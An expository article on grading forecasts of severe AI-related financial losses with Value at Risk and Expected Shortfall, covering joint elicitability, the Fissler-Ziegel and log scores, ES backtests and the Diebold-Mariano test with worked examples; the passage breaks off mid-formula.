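# Scoring forecasts of severe AI losses with Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall

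## What is being forecast, and in what terms

Banks, insurers and their supervisors use Value at Risk (VaR) and Expected Shortfall (ES) to describe rare, large losses. VaR is the loss at which the worst outcomes begin, and ES is the average loss among those outcomes. A bank's trading desk can compare its VaR with an actual profit or loss every day. Firms that build or insure artificial intelligence (AI) have far less data to check their forecasts against. A developer or insurer forecasts how bad the losses from AI could be, and years later a regulator, investor or policyholder wants to know whether the forecast was good.

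Some warnings about severe AI losses are too vague to score. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurers. No quarter's losses could show that warning to be wrong. To be scored, a forecast has to specify the quantity, the period and the probability.

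### What counts as a loss

A loss x is the monetary value of the harm AI causes in one forecast period, such as a quarter. Losses are positive numbers, so a larger x is worse.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, measures the loss a system causes as incremental loss, which is the loss with the system minus the loss under a stated baseline without it. Suppose a retailer's AI agent pays out $5 million in mistaken refunds in a quarter, and human staff would have paid out $3 million. The agent's incremental loss is then $2 million. It would be negative if the staff would have paid out more than the agent. Because nobody observes the baseline, two people can honestly arrive at different losses for the same quarter. Srivastava also distinguishes loss from exposure, the amount of AI use from which losses can arise. If an agent handles $1 billion of refunds,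 for example, that amount is exposure rather than loss.

A forecast in dollars tends to omit two kinds of harm. The first includes harms such as lost dignity or autonomy, which Srivastava declines to convert into prices and add to financial losses. The second is financial losses that are not labelled as AI losses. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* that these fall under cyber, liability and directors' and officers' policies.

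### Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall

The level, written α, is the probability that defines the tail, so at a level of 0.95 the tail is the worst 5% of outcomes. VaR, written v, is the loss that a period exceeds with probability 1−α. More exactly, it is the smallest amount for which the probability of losing no more than that amount is at least α. An exceedance is a period whose loss is larger than the forecast VaR. If quarterly forecasts at level 0.95 are right, exceedances occur on average once every twenty quarters, or five years.

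VaR is the loss at which the bad outcomes start, so a firm should expect to lose more than its VaR from time to time. *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, a standard from the Basel Committee, an international forum of bank supervisors, describes VaR as "a measure of the worst expected loss" at a given confidence level. That phrase can be misread as the most a firm could lose.

ES, written e, is the average loss in the worst 1−α of outcomes. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, define it as the average of VaR over all levels from α up to 1. This equals the average of the losses beyond VaR if the loss distribution is continuous, but the two can differ if many losses have exactly the same value, as can happen in insurance when claims reach policy limits.

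Suppose a firm loses $1 million in 90% of quarters, $10 million in 8% and $100 million in 2%. Its VaR at level 0.95 is $10 million. The worst 5% of outcomes are the 2% at $100 million and another 3% at $10 million, so ES is (2 × 100 + 3 × 10) / 5, or $46 million. The Basel Committee's wording, an average of the losses exceeding VaR, gives $100 million. Srivastava's formula averages the losses at or above VaR and gives $28 million. Anyone grading forecasts of capped claims should settle on a definition beforehand.

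The same firm shows why a supervisor wants ES as well as VaR. If it signs uncapped indemnities (Anthropic disclosed some in its filing, as Sellers reports) and its $100 million quarterly loss becomes $1 billion, VaR stays at $10 million but ES rises from $46 million to $406 million. VaR is the loss that is exceeded with a set probability, and it doesn't measure how far losses go beyond that point, so a firm can add risk in the worst few percent of outcomes without raising its reported VaR. Bank supervisors had seen this happen. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) said that the VaR rules had given banks an incentive to take on tail risk, and proposed replacing VaR with ES, at a level of 0.975, in the capital rules.

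ES also has a drawback, because no scoring function (a rule that gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known) can properly grade it alone. It has to be graded together with VaR.

### The Pareto distribution and a running example

How far ES lies above VaR depends on the shape of the tail. Actuaries have described large losses for about a century with the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto introduced for incomes. If m is the smallest possible loss, the chance of a loss larger than x is

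P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a, for x of at least m.

With a power-law tail, the chance of a loss larger than x falls as x to the power −a, where a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. With an index of 1.5, doubling the loss threshold divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, whether the threshold rises from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Under a bell curve, each further doubling would divide the chance by a much larger number than the one before.

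VaR follows from setting this chance equal to 1−α and solving for the loss:

v = m × (1−α)^(−1/a).

For ES, Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, use a convenient property. Among losses above any threshold, the distribution is again Pareto with the same index, only now it starts at the threshold. The mean of a Pareto distribution that starts at m is the integral of x × a × m^a / x^(a+1) from m to infinity, which comes to m × a/(a−1) if a is above 1. Put v in place of m and the result is

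e = v × a/(a−1).

If a is 1 or less, the integral grows without limit and ES is infinite. (Some textbooks call 1/a the tail index, which reverses the scale.) The table keeps VaR at $20 million and changes only the index.

| Tail index a | ES when VaR is $20 million | Share of exceedances above $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $30 million | 0.1% |
| 2 | $40 million | 1% |
| 1.5 | $60 million | 3.2% |
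| 1.2 | $120 million | 6.3% |
| 1 | infinite | 10% |

Five forecasters could agree on VaR to the dollar and still disagree about ES without bound.

The running example is the row with a tail index of 1.5, where quarterly AI losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $2.71 million. At level 0.95, VaR is $2.71 million × 20^(2/3), or $20 million, and ES is three times that, $60 million. Losses are below $4.3 million in half of all quarters and average $8.1 million per quarter. The worst 5% of quarters account for 37% of that average.

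The tail is also skewed. Half of the exceedances are below $32 million and four in five are below the ES of $60 million, but a few very large losses raise the average. A loss larger than ES occurs about once in 104 quarters, or 26 years, so someone who has seen only two or three exceedances will probably think $60 million is too high, even though it is exactly right.

The index of 1.5 is an assumption, not an estimate from AI losses. It is the midpoint of the range from 1 to 2 that actuaries usually apply to major damage losses, according to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024). The same paper gives 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, which would make ES infinite, and some AI losses may well resemble cyber losses more than fire losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, supports assuming a heavy tail, if not the exact index. It argues that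 incidents per unit of use appear to be getting rarer while the largest losses per incident grow, so rare and severe events could dominate the expected loss if developers do little to control them.

Charpentier and Flachaire caution that real losses also follow a Pareto distribution only far out in the tail, perhaps beyond the 99.9% point. The example simplifies this, but it doesn't require all losses to follow a Pareto distribution. If the chance of losing more than $20 million is 5%, and losses above that amount follow the power law, VaR and ES are the same regardless of how losses are distributed in ordinary quarters.

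Srivastava allows VaR or ES only where a defensible loss distribution exists, and otherwise asks for stress scenarios, which are severe but plausible events with their assumptions listed and no probability attached. This is a sound approach for a firm deciding whether it could survive a bad year. But the scenarios can't be scored later, because a scenario without a probability can't be proved wrong, whether or not the event happens.

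### Two questions for a backtest

Backtesting means recording forecasts and later comparing them with the outcomes. People use the word for two different exercises, which Nolde and Ziegel (2017) insist on separating in *Elicitability and backtesting*.

A calibration test, the traditional kind, asks whether one forecaster's numbers are right. The tester starts from the hypothesis that they are correct and looks for outcomes that would be very unlikely if they were, such as six exceedances in twenty quarters at level 0.95. A comparative test asks whether one forecaster's numbers are better than somebody else's. It needs a benchmark, meaning a reference forecast for the same periods, and a scoring function to grade both. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, start such a test from the hypothesis that the forecasts are at least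 as good as those of a standard procedure, which a regulator might specify. (They count losses as negative, so their level of 0.025 describes the same tail as 0.975 with losses positive.)

Testing whether a forecast is correct and comparing it with another forecast can lead to different conclusions. In the running example, forecasts of $25 million and $75 million are both wrong, and so are forecasts of $60 million and $180 million, but a regulator who had to choose would strongly prefer the first pair. A forecast can also pass a calibration test despite using little information. Fissler and colleagues simulated returns whose mean shifted every period. One forecaster knew the shift in advance, and the other knew only the long-run distribution. In 10,000 simulations of 250 periods each, calibration tests tended to pass the uninformed forecaster, because they judge a forecast only against the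 information used to make it. An AI insurer that reports the same VaR every quarter, and ignores what it knows about a client's growing use of agents, could benefit from the same leniency.

Passing either test does little to show that the forecasts are correct. Fissler and colleagues repeat Ronald Fisher's point that an experiment can disprove a hypothesis but never establish it. Nolde and Ziegel add that a tester would need to know how reliably the test catches wrong forecasts before concluding from a pass that the forecasts are correct, and forecasts can be wrong in too many ways to work that out.

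The tester can conclude even less from a single outcome. Suppose the correct forecast is a VaR of $20 million and an ES of $60 million, and a rival forecast is half as much, $10 million and $30 million. A quarterly loss below $10 million has a 95% chance under the rival forecast and an 86% chance under the correct one, so observing one barely helps to distinguish them. A loss of $45 million is above both VaRs, but under either forecast some losses will exceed VaR. Even a loss of $400 million, which would occur in about one quarter in 1,800 under the correct forecast, is grounds for suspicion but not a refutation, because a Pareto distribution leaves some chance of a loss of any size. ES is even harder to check than VaR because it is an average over many bad quarters, and one quarter supplies at most one of them.

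## Why Expected Shortfall must be scored together with Value at Risk

A regulator comparing two forecasters averages each one's penalties over many periods and prefers the one with the lower average. The comparison is fair only if the scoring function suits the quantity the regulator asked for. Simple scoring functions that suit VaR have long been known. No scoring function suits ES alone, but reporting VaR alongside it solves the problem, a result first proved in general in 2015.

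### Matching the score to the quantity

The best-known scoring function is squared error, (x − r)², where r is the forecast and x the loss. The firm in the earlier example loses $1 million in 90% of quarters, $10 million in 8% and $100 million in 2%, so its mean loss is $3.7 million. The expected squared error of a forecast r is the variance of the losses plus (r − 3.7)². The forecaster can't change the variance, so only a forecast of $3.7 million minimizes the expected penalty. Squared error is therefore strictly consistent for the mean. A quantity is elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent scoring function, so the mean is elicitable.

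Absolute error, |x − r|, favours the median over the mean. Its expected value is $4.86 million for a forecast of the true mean and $2.70 million for a forecast of $1 million, the median. A regulator who asked for the mean but graded it by absolute error would favour a forecaster who ignored every loss above $1 million.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated this kind of mistake with 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" knew the process and always forecast the true mean, while an "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05, regardless of the data. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had the lowest absolute error (0.96, against the statistician's 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast.

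Squared error has a weakness when losses are severe. Its expected value is finite only if the variance is, and a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 has infinite variance. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, gives a remedy that needs only a finite mean. In an equivalent form, choose a strictly concave function H, meaning a curve whose slope H′ keeps falling, and set

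S(r, x) = H(r) + H′(r)(x − r).

This is the height at x of the tangent to the curve at r. The average score over losses is the tangent's height at the mean loss. Because the curve is strictly concave, each tangent lies above it except at the point of contact. At the mean loss, the lowest tangent is therefore the one that touches the curve there, so the best forecast is the mean. With H(r) = −r², the formula gives squared error minus x², which ranks forecasters the same way as squared error because x² is the same for all of them. The joint score for VaR and ES is built the same way.

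For VaR the usual choice is the piecewise linear score,

S(v, x) = (1−α)v + 1{x > v}(x − v),

where 1{x > v} equals 1 if the loss is larger than v and 0 otherwise. At level 0.95 the forecaster pays 5 cents for every dollar of VaR, plus the whole excess whenever the loss is larger than VaR. Raising the forecast by a dollar costs 5 cents for certain and saves a dollar with the probability that the loss is above v. The increase pays for itself as long as that probability is more than 5%, so the expected penalty is lowest at the true VaR.

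### Why no score works for ES alone

At a level of 0.5, ES is the average of the worse half of outcomes. One firm is certain to lose 10, so its ES is 10. Another loses 20 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, so its ES is (20 + 0) / 2, which is also 10. A fair coin decides which of these two positions a third firm is in, so it loses 20 with probability 1/8, 10 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 3/8. The worse half of its outcomes consists of a probability of 1/8 at 20 and 3/8 at 10, so its ES is 12.5.

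| Loss | VaR at level 0.5 | ES at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 10 | 10 |
| 20 with probability 1/4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 10 | 12.5 |

Suppose a strictly consistent scoring function for ES existed. A forecast of 10 would then have a lower expected penalty than a forecast of 12.5 for both the certain loss and the gamble, because each has an ES of 10. The expected penalty under the mixture is the average of the expected penalties for the certain loss and the gamble, so 10 would have the lower expected penalty there too. But the ES of the mixture is 12.5, so strict consistency requires 12.5 to have the lower expected penalty. This is a contradiction, so no such function exists.

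The argument is an instance of a theorem from Osband's 1985 thesis. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable quantity, every mixture of them must have that value too. Nolde and Ziegel credit Weber (2006) with the first study of which risk measures have this property. Gneiting's proof that ES lacks it holds for any set of distributions that includes all those with finitely many possible losses. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) presents ES as the most striking example of a quantity that isn't elicitable.

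The result depends on allowing many shapes of distribution. If everyone agreed that losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, ES would always be three times VaR, and a regulator could divide each ES forecast by three and score it as a VaR forecast. But that assumption would rule out disagreement about how heavy the tail is, which is the reason for asking about ES.

Another response is to replace ES with an elicitable measure. The main candidate is the expectile, which is the threshold where the average amount by which losses exceed it and the average amount by which they fall below it are in a chosen ratio. Emmer and colleagues reviewed the case for switching and found too little evidence to justify replacing ES everywhere.

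### How reporting VaR solves the problem

The certain loss and the gamble have the same ES, but their VaRs are 10 and 0. A forecaster who has to report both numbers would give (10, 10) for one and (0, 10) for the other. The contradiction needs a single report that is correct for both, and now there isn't one. If two distributions do share both numbers, mixing them changes neither, because for a known VaR

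ES = v + (expected excess over v) / (1−α),

and the expected excess is a mean, which stays the same in a mixture of distributions that share it.

Emmer and colleagues call ES "conditionally elicitable" for this reason. They propose forecasting VaR first, then holding it fixed and grading ES as one would grade a mean. This is a practical way to check the parts of one forecasting method, but it helps less when two forecasters report different VaRs, because there is no common threshold to hold fixed.

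Variance, like ES, isn't elicitable alone, because mixing two distributions with the same variance can produce a different variance. A loss that is certain to be 0 and a loss that is certain to be 10 both have variance 0, but their equal mixture has variance 25. Statisticians already knew that the mean and variance are elicitable together, because they can be converted into the means of x and x² and back again. VaR and ES have no such conversion, and Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that pairs without one would generally not be elicitable. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) disproved this conjecture.

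The proof rests on a link between ES and the piecewise linear score. Divide that score by 1−α and call the result z:

z = v + 1{x > v}(x − v) / (1−α).

The mean of z equals ES when v is the true VaR and is higher for any other v, because the VaR score is strictly consistent. In the running example, where VaR is $20 million and ES is $60 million, the mean of z is $60 million when v is $20 million, $66.6 million when v is $10 million, and $68.3 million when v is $40 million.

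### The Fissler-Ziegel scoring functions

Fissler and Ziegel found a whole class of scoring functions for the pair, which Nolde and Ziegel restate with losses positive. It has two adjustable functions, g and H:

S(v, e, x) = (1−α)g(v) + 1{x > v}(g(x) − g(v)) + (1−α)H(e) + H′(e)[(1−α)(v − e) + 1{x > v}(x − v)].

(Nolde and Ziegel write G₁ for g, a script G₂ for H and a plain G₂ for its slope H′. The last two are easy to confuse.)

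The terms in g are the VaR score with an increasing function applied to every amount. They score only the VaR forecast, and setting g to zero removes them. The terms in H equal (1−α)[H(e) + H′(e)(z − e)], which is Brehmer's score for a mean with z in place of the loss.

For strict consistency, H must be strictly increasing and strictly concave, and g must not decrease. The expected value of the H terms is proportional to the height, at the mean of z, of the tangent to H at e. Because H is increasing, the tangent slopes upward, so its height is lowest when the mean of z is lowest. This happens at the true VaR, where the mean of z equals ES. Because H is strictly concave, the tangent that touches the curve at ES is lower there than any other tangent, so the best e is the true ES. A wrong VaR or a wrong ES therefore raises the expected score. Fissler and Ziegel's proof uses the same two steps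 in a more general setting.

The theorem also requires a finite mean loss, which rules out Pareto distributions with an index of 1 or less. It requires a unique VaR as well. The firm with losses of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million has no unique VaR at level 0.98, because any amount between $10 million and $100 million separates the worst 2% of outcomes from the rest. A VaR forecast of $90 million therefore has the same expected score as one of $10 million. A false report still can't have a better expected score than the true one, but several VaR forecasts tie for the best. Claims that cluster at a few policy limits could create similar gaps between possible losses.

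Fissler and Ziegel showed that, under some further technical conditions, every strictly consistent score for the pair has this form. In each of these scores, the slope H′(e), which depends on the ES forecast, multiplies a term that contains the VaR forecast v, so the score cannot be split into a VaR grade plus a separate ES grade.

The 2015 paper uses the same reversed signs as the shorter note by Fissler and colleagues, so ES lies below VaR, the indicator marks outcomes at or below VaR, and the function that corresponds to H is convex instead of concave. Applying a formula from one sign convention to data in the other would score the wrong tail.

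The theorem originally had a more general part, which let one of the two functions fall if the other made up for it over a restricted range of forecasts. This part was incomplete. Fissler and Ziegel (2019), in *Supplement to "Erratum"*, give a counterexample at the equivalent of level 0.95. When the loss is certain to be zero, the true pair (0, 0) scores −2, but a false report with a VaR of −2 and an ES of 1.8 gets a better (lower) score of −11.61. They add a condition that excludes such cases, and confirm that the original result holds without this condition for all pairs with ES at least as large as VaR and for all pairs with positive ES.

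The correction bears on an earlier proposal by Acerbi and Székely (2014), who published a score for the pair before the general theorem. In the notation above, their score uses g(v) = Wv²/2 and H(e) = −e²/2, where W is a constant the user sets. This H slopes downward, which by itself would reward a wrong VaR, and the g terms outweigh it only if ES is less than W times VaR. Acerbi and Székely had shown only that the true values score better than nearby forecasts. Fissler and Ziegel proved that they also score better than distant ones, and their later condition holds whenever W is above 1.

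The restriction is awkward for AI losses because setting W at 4 would rule out every Pareto tail with an index of 4/3 or less before anyone had seen the data. Nolde and Ziegel say that in practice there is generally no way to know how large W has to be, and they prefer scores that don't need it.

### Two forecasters and the log score

One of the scores Nolde and Ziegel use instead sets g to zero and H to the natural logarithm:

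S(v, e, x) = 1{x > v}(x − v)/e + (1−α)(v/e − 1 + log e).

The score divides the excess over VaR by the forecast ES, so a forecaster who predicted a severe tail receives a smaller penalty when a severe loss occurs. The log e term increases the penalty for a higher ES forecast in every period.

Suppose forecaster A reports a VaR of $10 million and an ES of $30 million, and forecaster B reports $20 million and $60 million, the true values in the running example. Their scores below are calculated with amounts in $ millions and a level of 0.95.

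| Loss in the quarter | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10 million | 0.137 | 0.171 |
| $15 million | 0.303 | 0.171 |
| $100 million | 3.137 | 1.505 |
| Expected score | 0.231 | 0.205 |

B's expected score is about 0.026 lower than A's per quarter, but A has the lower score whenever the loss is below about $11 million, which happens in 88% of quarters. In a quiet quarter A's score is about 0.035 lower than B's, and a single loss of $100 million erases A's advantage from 47 quiet quarters. The theorem guarantees only that the true values have the lowest expected score. It doesn't establish how long a record must be before the average scores reflect that, which is a question for the Diebold-Mariano test.

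B's advantage also does not split into separate parts for VaR and ES, because the gain from correcting VaR depends on the ES reported with it. Correcting A's VaR first lowers the expected score by 0.011, and then correcting its ES lowers it by another 0.015. In the opposite order, correcting the ES lowers the score by 0.021, and then correcting the VaR lowers it by 0.005.

Joint scoring can produce rankings that a regulator interested mainly in ES wouldn't expect. A forecaster who reports a VaR of $10 million and the correct ES of $60 million has an expected score of 0.2102. One who reports the correct VaR of $20 million and an ES of $40 million, a third too low, ranks higher with a lower expected score of 0.2094. For a forecaster who reports a VaR of $10 million, the ES with the best expected score is $66.6 million, the mean of z at that VaR, rather than the true $60 million.

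Nolde and Ziegel note that when VaR is scored alone, moving a forecast closer to the true value from the same side always lowers its expected score. No equally clear rule holds when VaR and ES are scored together. A forecaster who wins on the joint score did better on the two numbers together, but calling that a win on ES would overstate the result.

### Choosing a score from the class

Fissler and colleagues called the choice among these scores a question of prime practical interest and left it open. One reasonable requirement is that the ranking shouldn't depend on the currency unit. Switching from millions of dollars to dollars multiplies v, e and x by a million. The two ratios in the log score don't change, and log e rises by the same amount for every forecast. A's score in a quiet quarter goes from 0.137 to 0.827 and B's from 0.171 to 0.862, so the difference stays at 0.035.

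Other choices fail this requirement. In a simulation, Fissler and colleagues used g(v) = v and a logistic function that, when losses are counted as positive, gives H′(e) = 1/(1 + exp(e)). This worked for simulated returns whose ES was in single digits. For AI losses in $ millions, an ES of 30 makes H′ about one ten-trillionth, so the ES part of the score nearly vanishes and the regulator is in effect grading VaR alone. If the same forecast is expressed in $ billions, H′ is 0.49 and the ES part affects the score again.

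Nolde and Ziegel also cite Patton and Sheppard, who found that the equivalent of the log score gave Diebold-Mariano tests the most power overall. This result is for volatility forecasts, so it is only suggestive for forecasts of tail losses.

Currency units don't settle the matter, because several scores pass. Another one sets H to the square root of e:

S(v, e, x) = 1{x > v}(x − v)/(2√e) + (1−α)(v + e)/(2√e).

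Changing the unit multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. But the square-root score and the log score can rank two forecasters differently when both are wrong. Suppose C and D both report the correct VaR of $20 million, but C reports an ES of $30 million and D reports $140 million.

| Forecaster | Reported ES | Expected log score | Expected square-root score |
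|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $60 million | 0.205 | 0.387 |
| C | $30 million | 0.220 | 0.411 |
| D | $140 million | 0.219 | 0.423 |

D does better than C on the log score but worse on the square-root score. Both scores are strictly consistent and rank the true forecast first, but they weigh overestimates and underestimates of ES differently. When the VaR forecast is correct, the square-root score penalizes forecasts of half and twice the true ES equally, while the log score penalizes the forecast of half more.

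Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, cite Patton (2016) for the point that rankings can depend on the score if the models are wrong, or if each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. They expect both conditions to be common in practice, and both are very likely common with AI losses. But if one forecaster has all the other's information and more, and both use what they know correctly, the better-informed forecaster does at least as well on every consistent score.

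Ziegel and colleagues offer a way to avoid picking one score. They drop the g terms to give ES as much weight as possible, and show that every remaining score is a weighted combination of simple scores, one for each threshold t. If we count losses as positive and omit a term that is the same for every forecaster, the simple score is z − t when the forecast ES is at most t, and zero otherwise.

They interpret this as the result of selling an option. In the insurance equivalent, a forecaster can sell cover for losses above the forecast VaR, v, at a premium of (1−α)(t − v), and does so whenever the forecast ES is no higher than the threshold t. With t at $50 million, A sells the cover for 5% of $40 million, or $2 million a quarter, but the expected payout is $2.8 million. B forecasts an ES of $60 million, so B declines to sell. The simple score is the seller's loss on this contract, up to a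 constant factor.

A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average simple score against the threshold. If one curve is never above the other, that forecaster does at least as well on every score in the family. In expectation, A and B score the same at thresholds below $30 million, where both decline to sell, and B scores better at every threshold from $30 million up. The curves for C and D cross at $60 million, so neither dominates. At thresholds above both forecasters' ES, both sell, so only their VaRs can make their scores differ, even though this family gives ES the most weight.

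Ziegel and colleagues tested the method on about ten years of daily returns from two stock indices, the American S&P 500 and the German DAX. They compared a model that used price movements within each day, a model that used only closing prices, and a simple historical average. The within-day model clearly outperformed the historical average on both indices. It also did better than the closing-price model on the S&P 500, but on the DAX the test couldn't reject dominance in either direction between these two models, even with 2,494 daily observations. It would take more than 600 years to collect that many quarterly AI losses.

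A regulator who needs a verdict may therefore have to choose one score. Gneiting advises telling forecasters in advance either which scoring function will apply or which quantity to report. For severe AI losses, there is a good argument for naming the log score, because an ES that is too low leaves policyholders with unpaid claims, while one that is too high mostly makes the firm hold extra capital.

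## How a Diebold-Mariano test compares two forecasters

A regulator who scores two forecasters will nearly always find one ahead of the other, even if they are equally good. The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether the lead is larger than luck would usually produce. Bank supervisors have mostly relied instead on calibration tests, which check one forecaster's numbers without comparing them to another's. Statisticians proposed comparing forecasters because of the weaknesses of calibration tests.

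### Testing a single forecaster

The simplest calibration test is a count of exceedances. If a VaR forecast at level 0.95 is right, every quarter brings an exceedance with probability 5%, whatever happened in the quarters before. The number of exceedances in n quarters then follows a binomial distribution:

P(k exceedances) = [n! / (k! (n−k)!)] × 0.05^k × 0.95^(n−k).

Over twenty quarters, a correct forecaster has three or more exceedances 7.5% of the time, four or more 1.6% of the time, and six or more about 0.03% of the time. A tester who accepts at most a 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecaster therefore rejects when there are four or more exceedances.

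Nolde and Ziegel note that this result requires almost no assumptions about the losses. They can be heavy-tailed, and their distribution can change every quarter, as long as the forecasts account for the changes. But the result holds only if each forecast covers just the next period. If an insurer issues a twelve-month forecast every quarter, one disastrous quarter falls inside four forecast periods and can cause four exceedances.

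The count of exceedances doesn't depend on their size, so a loss of $21 million and a loss of $2 billion each add one. Acerbi and Szekely (2017) showed in *General properties of backtestable statistics* that the count also doesn't measure the error in VaR. Too many exceedances suggest that the VaR forecast is too low, but don't show by how much.

Tests of ES use the sizes. Nolde and Ziegel describe one that Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey introduced in 2000. The tester takes each loss beyond VaR, subtracts the ES forecast, divides by the forecast volatility so that calm and turbulent periods count equally, and averages the results. These exceedance residuals should average zero. With a tail index of 1.5 volatility is infinite, so a tester of AI losses would need a different yardstick. Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, divide by the ES forecast itself. With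 losses counted as positive, their first two test statistics are

Z₁ = 1 − (average of x/e over the exceedances)

Z₂ = 1 − (sum of x/e over the exceedances) / (n(1−α)).

Z₁ and Z₂ both have an expected value of zero if the forecasts are right, and negative values are a sign that the forecasts are too low. Z₁ depends only on the size of the exceedances, while Z₂ also depends on their number.

In an example record of twenty quarters, seventeen have losses below $10 million and the other three have losses of $12 million, $15 million and $40 million. Forecaster A from the earlier example, with a VaR of $10 million and an ES of $30 million, has three exceedances where one was expected, too few for the binomial test to reject the VaR. The three losses average $22.3 million, so Z₁ is 0.26, which makes A's ES look too high even though it is half the true value. Z₂ is −1.23.

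A longer record wouldn't help Z₁ detect the error in A's forecasts. In the running example, losses above $10 million do average $30 million, so A's ES is correct for losses beyond A's own VaR. A's forecasts are wrong only about how often losses exceed that VaR. Acerbi and Szekely therefore intended Z₁ to be used after a separate test of VaR.

Their third statistic, Z₃, uses the whole forecast distribution. For each past loss, the tester looks up the probability the forecaster gave to a loss of that size or smaller. These probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tester converts them back into losses, estimates ES from those losses, and compares the estimate with the ES implied by the forecast distribution.

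In simulations of 250 days, Acerbi and Szekely had a forecaster predict nearly normal tails when the true tail index was 3, and shifted the true distribution so that the forecaster's VaR at level 0.975 was still correct. Their ES test Z₁ detected the error 92% of the time, Z₃ 80%, and Z₂ 39%, while a count of exceedances at level 0.99 detected it 34% of the time. So a forecaster with the right VaR but the wrong tail can often pass an exceedance count and still fail a test of ES.

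The drawback is that the tester needs more than VaR and ES for each period. To judge how unusual a value of Z₁ or Z₃ is, the tester has to simulate losses from the distribution behind the forecast. Z₂ mostly avoids this requirement. For 250 days at level 0.975, a value below about −0.7 is significant at 5% for a wide range of tails, and the 0.01% threshold stays near −1.8 for most of them. But with a tail index of 3 the 0.01% threshold drops to −4.4, and tails with an index between 1 and 2 are heavier still. A regulator who collected only VaR and ES from AI insurers would have to assume a tail shape to run the test.

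### The dispute over whether ES can be backtested

After Gneiting proved that ES isn't elicitable, many people in finance concluded that nobody could backtest it. In October 2013 the Basel Committee proposed ES for setting capital but kept VaR as the measure to backtest. Acerbi and Szekely wrote in 2017 that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors later chose VaR for its capital standard, partly because it saw no backtest for ES.

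In their 2014 paper, Acerbi and Szekely called this a misconception. They pointed out that VaR is elicitable, but supervisors had never used that property. Supervisors counted exceedances, which works because each period either has an exceedance or doesn't, with a known probability. Scores are for choosing among models of the same events, whereas a regulator has to approve or reject each bank's model on an absolute scale.

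Fissler and colleagues agree that calibration tests don't need elicitability. Ranking forecasters does need it, because a ranking by average score is fair only if the score is strictly consistent. The remaining dispute was over whether supervisors need rankings. Acerbi and Szekely expected joint scoring to make no difference to regulation. Fissler and colleagues replied, in effect, that a regulator who rejects a bank's model must put something else in its place. Under the Basel plans, the fallback was a standardised approach, which might fail the same test and be worse than the model it replaced. This seems the stronger argument when a regulator has a fallback forecast to impose. Most AI losses today have no such fallback, so a calibration test may be all that a regulator can run.

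Acerbi and Szekely refined their position in 2017. They strictly defined a backtest as a function of one forecast and one outcome whose expected value is zero when the forecast is correct and rises with the forecast. ES has no backtest by this definition, but it does have what they call a ridge backtest, which also uses the VaR forecast but is not very sensitive to errors in it. The sensitivity is low because the mean of z, the quantity from the joint score, is lowest at the true VaR, where it equals ES. An error in VaR can therefore make the ES forecast look too low but never too high, which is the safer mistake for a supervisor.

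### The statistic, step by step

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published their comparative test in 1995. Looking back, Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, described it as extremely simple, "almost embarrassingly so". The tester scores both forecasters in every period t with the same scoring function and takes the difference:

d_t = S(v_A, e_A, x_t) − S(v_B, e_B, x_t).

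Then the tester averages the differences and divides by the standard error of that average:

DM = (mean of d) / (standard error of the mean).

If the two forecasters are equally good and the record is long, DM follows a standard normal distribution, with 5% of values above 1.645 and 5% below −1.645. Lower scores are better, so a value above 1.645 is evidence for B and a value below −1.645 is evidence for A.

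For example, over the same twenty quarters, forecaster B reports the true values, a VaR of $20 million and an ES of $60 million, and the tester uses the log score.

| Loss in the quarter | Quarters | Score of A | Score of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $10 million | 17 | 0.137 | 0.171 | −0.035 |
| $12 million | 1 | 0.203 | 0.171 | 0.032 |
| $15 million | 1 | 0.303 | 0.171 | 0.132 |
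| $40 million | 1 | 1.137 | 0.505 | 0.632 |

The differences average 0.0103 in B's favour. Their standard deviation is 0.152, and dividing by the square root of 20 gives a standard error of 0.034. DM is therefore 0.31. By the normal approximation, if the two forecasters were equally good, B would lead by at least this much 38% of the time, so the record doesn't show which forecaster is better.

If the $40 million loss had been an ordinary quarter below $10 million, DM would have been −2.6, a significant win for A, even though both of A's numbers are half what they should be. There is a 36% chance that twenty quarters pass without a loss above $20 million. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, found a similar problem in simulations of financial returns. With records of up to two years and extreme levels, the statistic was heavily skewed, and the test favoured the worse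 forecaster often enough to matter.

The simple standard error in this example treats the quarters as independent. They may not be, because a flaw in one widely used model could cause claims for several quarters in a row. Consecutive score differences would then resemble each other, and the record would hold less information than its length suggests. The usual correction estimates the variance of the mean as

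[γ(0) + 2(w₁γ(1) + w₂γ(2) + …)] / n,

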